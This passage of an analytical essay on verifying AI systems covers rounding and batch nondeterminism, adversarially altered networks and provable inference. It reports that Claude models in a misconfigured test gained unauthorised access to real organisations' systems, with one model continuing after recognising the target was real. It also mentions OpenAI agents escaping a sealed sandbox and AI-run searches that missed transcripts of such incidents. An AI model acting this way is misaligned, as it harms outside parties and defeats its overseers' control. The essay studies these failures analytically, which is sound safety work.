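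The failure on number formats is the clearest, because the misbehaviour actually occurs and no tool found it. The bottom row is more debatable, because nobody saw that network misbehave. Szász and colleagues argue that a sound verifier should still reject it, because listing every order that a complicated machine might use is very hard. A developer who controls the machine could reasonably disagree. The verifiers also had no information about where the networks would run and were not designed to use it.

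With one of the software libraries on a graphics processor (GPU), the easy version classified 0.11% of test images correctly when it received them one at a time, and 98.11% when it received ten at a time. Two testers who used these different batch sizes would therefore reach opposite verdicts on the network, and both would be right. If either tester refined a verifier by adding their verdict to its list of exceptions, that entry would be wrong for the other batch size.

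The list would need an entry for each pair of system and environment, so running a system on a new GPU would require a new entry. In the neural network competition, an input is enough to prove a violation, but the same input may not produce that violation on another machine. With each counterexample, a tool would also have to report the conditions under which it ran the network.

### Certifying rounded arithmetic

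All of these networks came from people trying to fool verifiers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides evidence on ordinary ones. The method he studies uses the margin, which is the gap between the score of the winning class and the score of another class. It calculates a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the margin can change for each unit of change in the input. If the input may move by up to ε, the method certifies it when

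margin > L · ε.

If the margin is 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the class cannot change. This check takes milliseconds. Tobler and colleagues had already built a certifier of this kind, with a formal proof that it is correct for exact arithmetic.

Murray looked for false certificates, where the certifier approves an input but the network, running in 32-bit floating point, gives a different class to another input within ε of it. He found them for all three of Tobler and colleagues' image networks, but at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally test, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found none. Tiny rounding errors can be absorbed there because L usually overestimates how fast the margin changes and most images pass with room to spare.

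He then altered the weights of the same networks so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while the certifier's calculation stayed almost the same. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. The search found false certificates for 24 of them. It also found 204 among the certified clothing images (2.5%) and 370 among the certified small colour photographs (7.9%), and it may have missed others. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals because its calculation does not include the rounding.

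A larger L would not solve this. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are, so the change in output per unit of change in input has no limit. Murray adds a separate allowance for rounding. If rounding can shift a margin by at most 0.1, the example above needs an allowance of 0.1 for the original input and 0.1 for the changed one. The margin of 2 still exceeds 1.5 + 0.2, so the original image is still certified. An image with a margin of 1.6 would no longer be certified.

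The repaired certifier rejects every false certificate that Murray had found and still takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. It loses few correct certificates except on the colour photographs, where measuring the network at higher precision recovers most of the loss. A computer-checked proof covers the theory but not the program that Murray ran. The proof also assumes a standard form of rounding and simple networks with units such as ReLUs, so it does not yet apply to language models. Szász and colleagues mention another option, fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error.

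### Identical prompts, different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Normally the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, but at "temperature zero" it always picks the most probable one. A fixed prompt should then always produce the same answer.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and had it generate 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", with further differences later in the text.

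Thinking Machines Lab shows that parallel processing does not cause a language model's output to vary between identical requests. Many engineers think it does because they assume a GPU adds numbers in whatever order its cores finish. But the operations a language model uses to produce text add in a fixed order for a given workload, so a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

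A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes to keep all the GPU's cores busy. Each user's result therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues its answer from a different word.

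*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that changing the number or type of GPUs changes a model's answers and can change its benchmark scores. The effect is especially strong in models that reason at length before they answer, because a small early difference can lead to different reasoning and a different answer.

Neither experiment measured safety, and the answer "Queens" is no more dangerous than "New York City". But suppose a forbidden output lay on the branch that only 8 answers in 1,000 took. A single test would miss it 99.2% of the time. A tester who did find it might run the same prompt again, see a harmless answer, and conclude that the first result was a mistake. The tester would need about 370 repetitions to have a 95% chance of seeing it again, assuming server traffic varies as it did before.

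In principle, treating the whole batch as the input would make the system deterministic again. But a company testing a model through someone else's service does not see the other users' requests, and a verdict about one batch would not apply to the next. Randomness that a program generates itself is a milder problem, since a verifier can try every sequence of coin flips, as in Moser and colleagues' argument about randomised gates.

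### The cost of a fixed order

Thinking Machines Lab's fix makes the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. It required new code for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. With the new code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The fixed order slows the software because it sometimes leaves part of the GPU idle. In a test with 1,000 short requests to a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved one took 42, which is 61.5% longer than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that another serving program, SGLang, reduced the average slowdown to 34.35%. SGLang can also repeat answers at higher temperatures if the user fixes the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

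This repair makes tests repeatable and could also help verification. Interval analysis is practically sound on a deterministic machine if it follows the machine's order, precision and rounding rules, so a fixed order would give a future verifier a definite order to follow. The order may still change with a new type of GPU or a new version of the software, and the old verdicts would then need checking again. A fixed order also does not make any answer safer, because if that order leads to the forbidden output, every user who sends that prompt will receive it.

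### When the surroundings change

Even a repeatable output can have different effects in different environments. If a user of the toy program Backup has set the destination folder to synchronise with an online storage service, the copied file then leaves the machine, even though Backup's code has not changed. Similarly, a note that one user leaves in an agent's memory today may change how the agent treats another user's request tomorrow.

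Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's proof about robots allows for some of this by treating sensor readings as input. But a property such as "never enters a computer system without permission" also depends on which system is at the other end of the connection and who owns it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that a test environment was not what the testers believed. The evaluations asked Claude models to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were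 affected.

In a sealed environment, the same attempts would have counted as success at the task. Testing these models in a correctly configured environment would therefore not have shown what they would do in the faulty one. Four of the six failures came from a single evaluation, whose fictional company had the same name as a real website, so an average failure rate over all 141,006 runs would be a poor guide to behaviour in the next environment.

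The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real system, and continued in all four of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, since each model had a different task.

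Anthropic classes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but its own evidence is mixed. The models had false information, but Opus 4.7 carried on after working out the truth. Anthropic also reported in a later post that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took unauthorised actions in that case too. By the end of August, Anthropic was describing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as alignment problems.

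If Anthropic closed the internet connection and repeated the evaluations, the violations would presumably disappear. This would be a good fix for the environment, but it would not show that the models had changed. Separating the environment's effect from the model's requires rerunning the same weights while changing one feature of the environment at a time, which Anthropic says it is doing.

Its other fixes concern the environment. Before every evaluation, testers should confirm that the sandbox is sealed and the task is solvable, because agents often look for another way when the intended one is blocked. Prompts should give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not claims that may be false, such as "You do not have internet access". A monitor should stop any run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic mainly lost time, as it suspended evaluations by outside partners and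 paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These tests also ran without the filters that block misuse of released models. Anthropic says the filters would have blocked the behaviour. That may well be true, but a model with filters is a different system and needs its own tests.

### Checkers that are language models

Developers increasingly use language models to check other models, since people cannot read hundreds of thousands of transcripts. Such a checker's verdict can vary with the load on the server, the type of GPU and the wording of its instructions. Ding and Zhang's theorem requires a verifier that always gives the same text the same verdict. If the checker's verdict on a witness changes between runs, reversing one of its answers no longer reliably gives the truth. Running the checker with a fixed order of additions and a fixed seed would meet the theorem's requirement,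 but would slow the checker by the amount given above.

A repeatable checker can still miss things. Anthropic's first review of its transcripts relied on a search by AI agents. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

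That result is reassuring only to the extent that the wider search was better than the first, not merely larger. The miss shows that a clean result from such a search can be wrong, and people found the error by accident while doing something else. It does not show that the checker gave unstable verdicts, since the problem was which transcripts the search included.

People also make errors when they review a verifier's warnings. Automated monitors at Anthropic flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Meyer warned of the same problem in program analysis.

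### Proofs that include a model of the world

If behaviour depends on the surroundings, a verifier could include a description of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a general form of this approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or that the risk stays below a set limit.

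Once someone has written down the world model, the system and its surroundings form a single text again, and the proofs about refinement apply to it, but the text may not match the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, argues that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. He would prefer people to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

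Anthropic's incidents illustrate his point. The prompt contained a small world model in which there was no internet. A verifier could have validly proved that no action within that model affects a real organisation, but the incidents would still have happened.

Refinement is also harder for a world model than for a simplified model of a program. Clarke and colleagues' method can start from a model that allows at least everything the real program can do, because the program's code is available. An incomplete world model instead leaves out things that can happen, and no check inside the model will reveal them. Developers learn of them from incidents or from someone who anticipates them.

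Other critics stress how much a world model would need to contain. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed that machines that synthesise DNA should have to prove that each product is safe for humans. A complete proof would require an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of its starting state. Biology is nowhere near providing these, and Hatfield-Dodds estimates that it would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Critics also point to space missions, where engineers have proved that landing software works as designed but not that the spacecraft will land, because the proof doesn't cover weather, worn parts or faulty sensors.

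Advocates reply that engineers can choose designs they are able to verify. They point out that physics already has precise laws for everyday conditions, that each branch of engineering has its own tested models, and that AI is rapidly getting better at finding proofs. An untrusted AI could supply a design with a proof, and a simple trusted program could check the proof. Their most concrete aim is to protect infrastructure, for example with software that has no security holes and hardware that never leaks its secret keys.

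The two sides are partly discussing different properties. The reply is convincing for a property like "this chip never reveals its key", because people design the chip and can describe it fully, at least if the physical model covers every way a signal could escape. It is much weaker for "this molecule is harmless", which concerns bodies that nobody designed. Better theorem provers would not supply the missing knowledge of biology.

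Containing an AI agent is an intermediate case. A verified barrier that blocks all outside traffic might have prevented Anthropic's incidents if someone had installed it correctly. Verifying it would require a model of only the barrier, not the whole internet. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, and a proof about the barrier's software could exclude that sort of flaw. But an agent that has to work online cannot do its job behind a barrier that blocks everything. Its developers would have to specify which of many ordinary-looking requests could harm some other system, which again requires knowledge of the other systems.

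Hatfield-Dodds has two objections that do not involve the world model. One is that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verifiers, which fits the record of the competitions. The other is that conclusions based on exact arithmetic are "completely irrelevant" to real networks. Murray's results suggest that this is overstated, since certificates based on exact arithmetic survived his search at normal distances in untampered networks. They failed when someone had altered the weights, so the objection holds in full where a verifier has to protect against a dishonest supplier.

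### Showing that the verified system is the one in use

A correct proof about a system does not show that the replies a user receives come from that system. A provider could switch to a cheaper model, or an intruder could alter the replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a partial solution called FlashProve. A provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights, which would no longer match if the weights were changed. It can then attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it, and the user can check this proof without seeing the weights.

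Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, once per model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A provider could therefore prove a sample of its replies much more easily than all of them.

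FlashProve would let an evaluator confirm that a service runs the model that passed the tests. It cannot establish whether the model behaves well, what the tools and memory around it do, or whether a DNA synthesiser matches its blueprint. Anthropic also does not promise that FlashProve's own paper, formal protocol in Lean and running code match one another.
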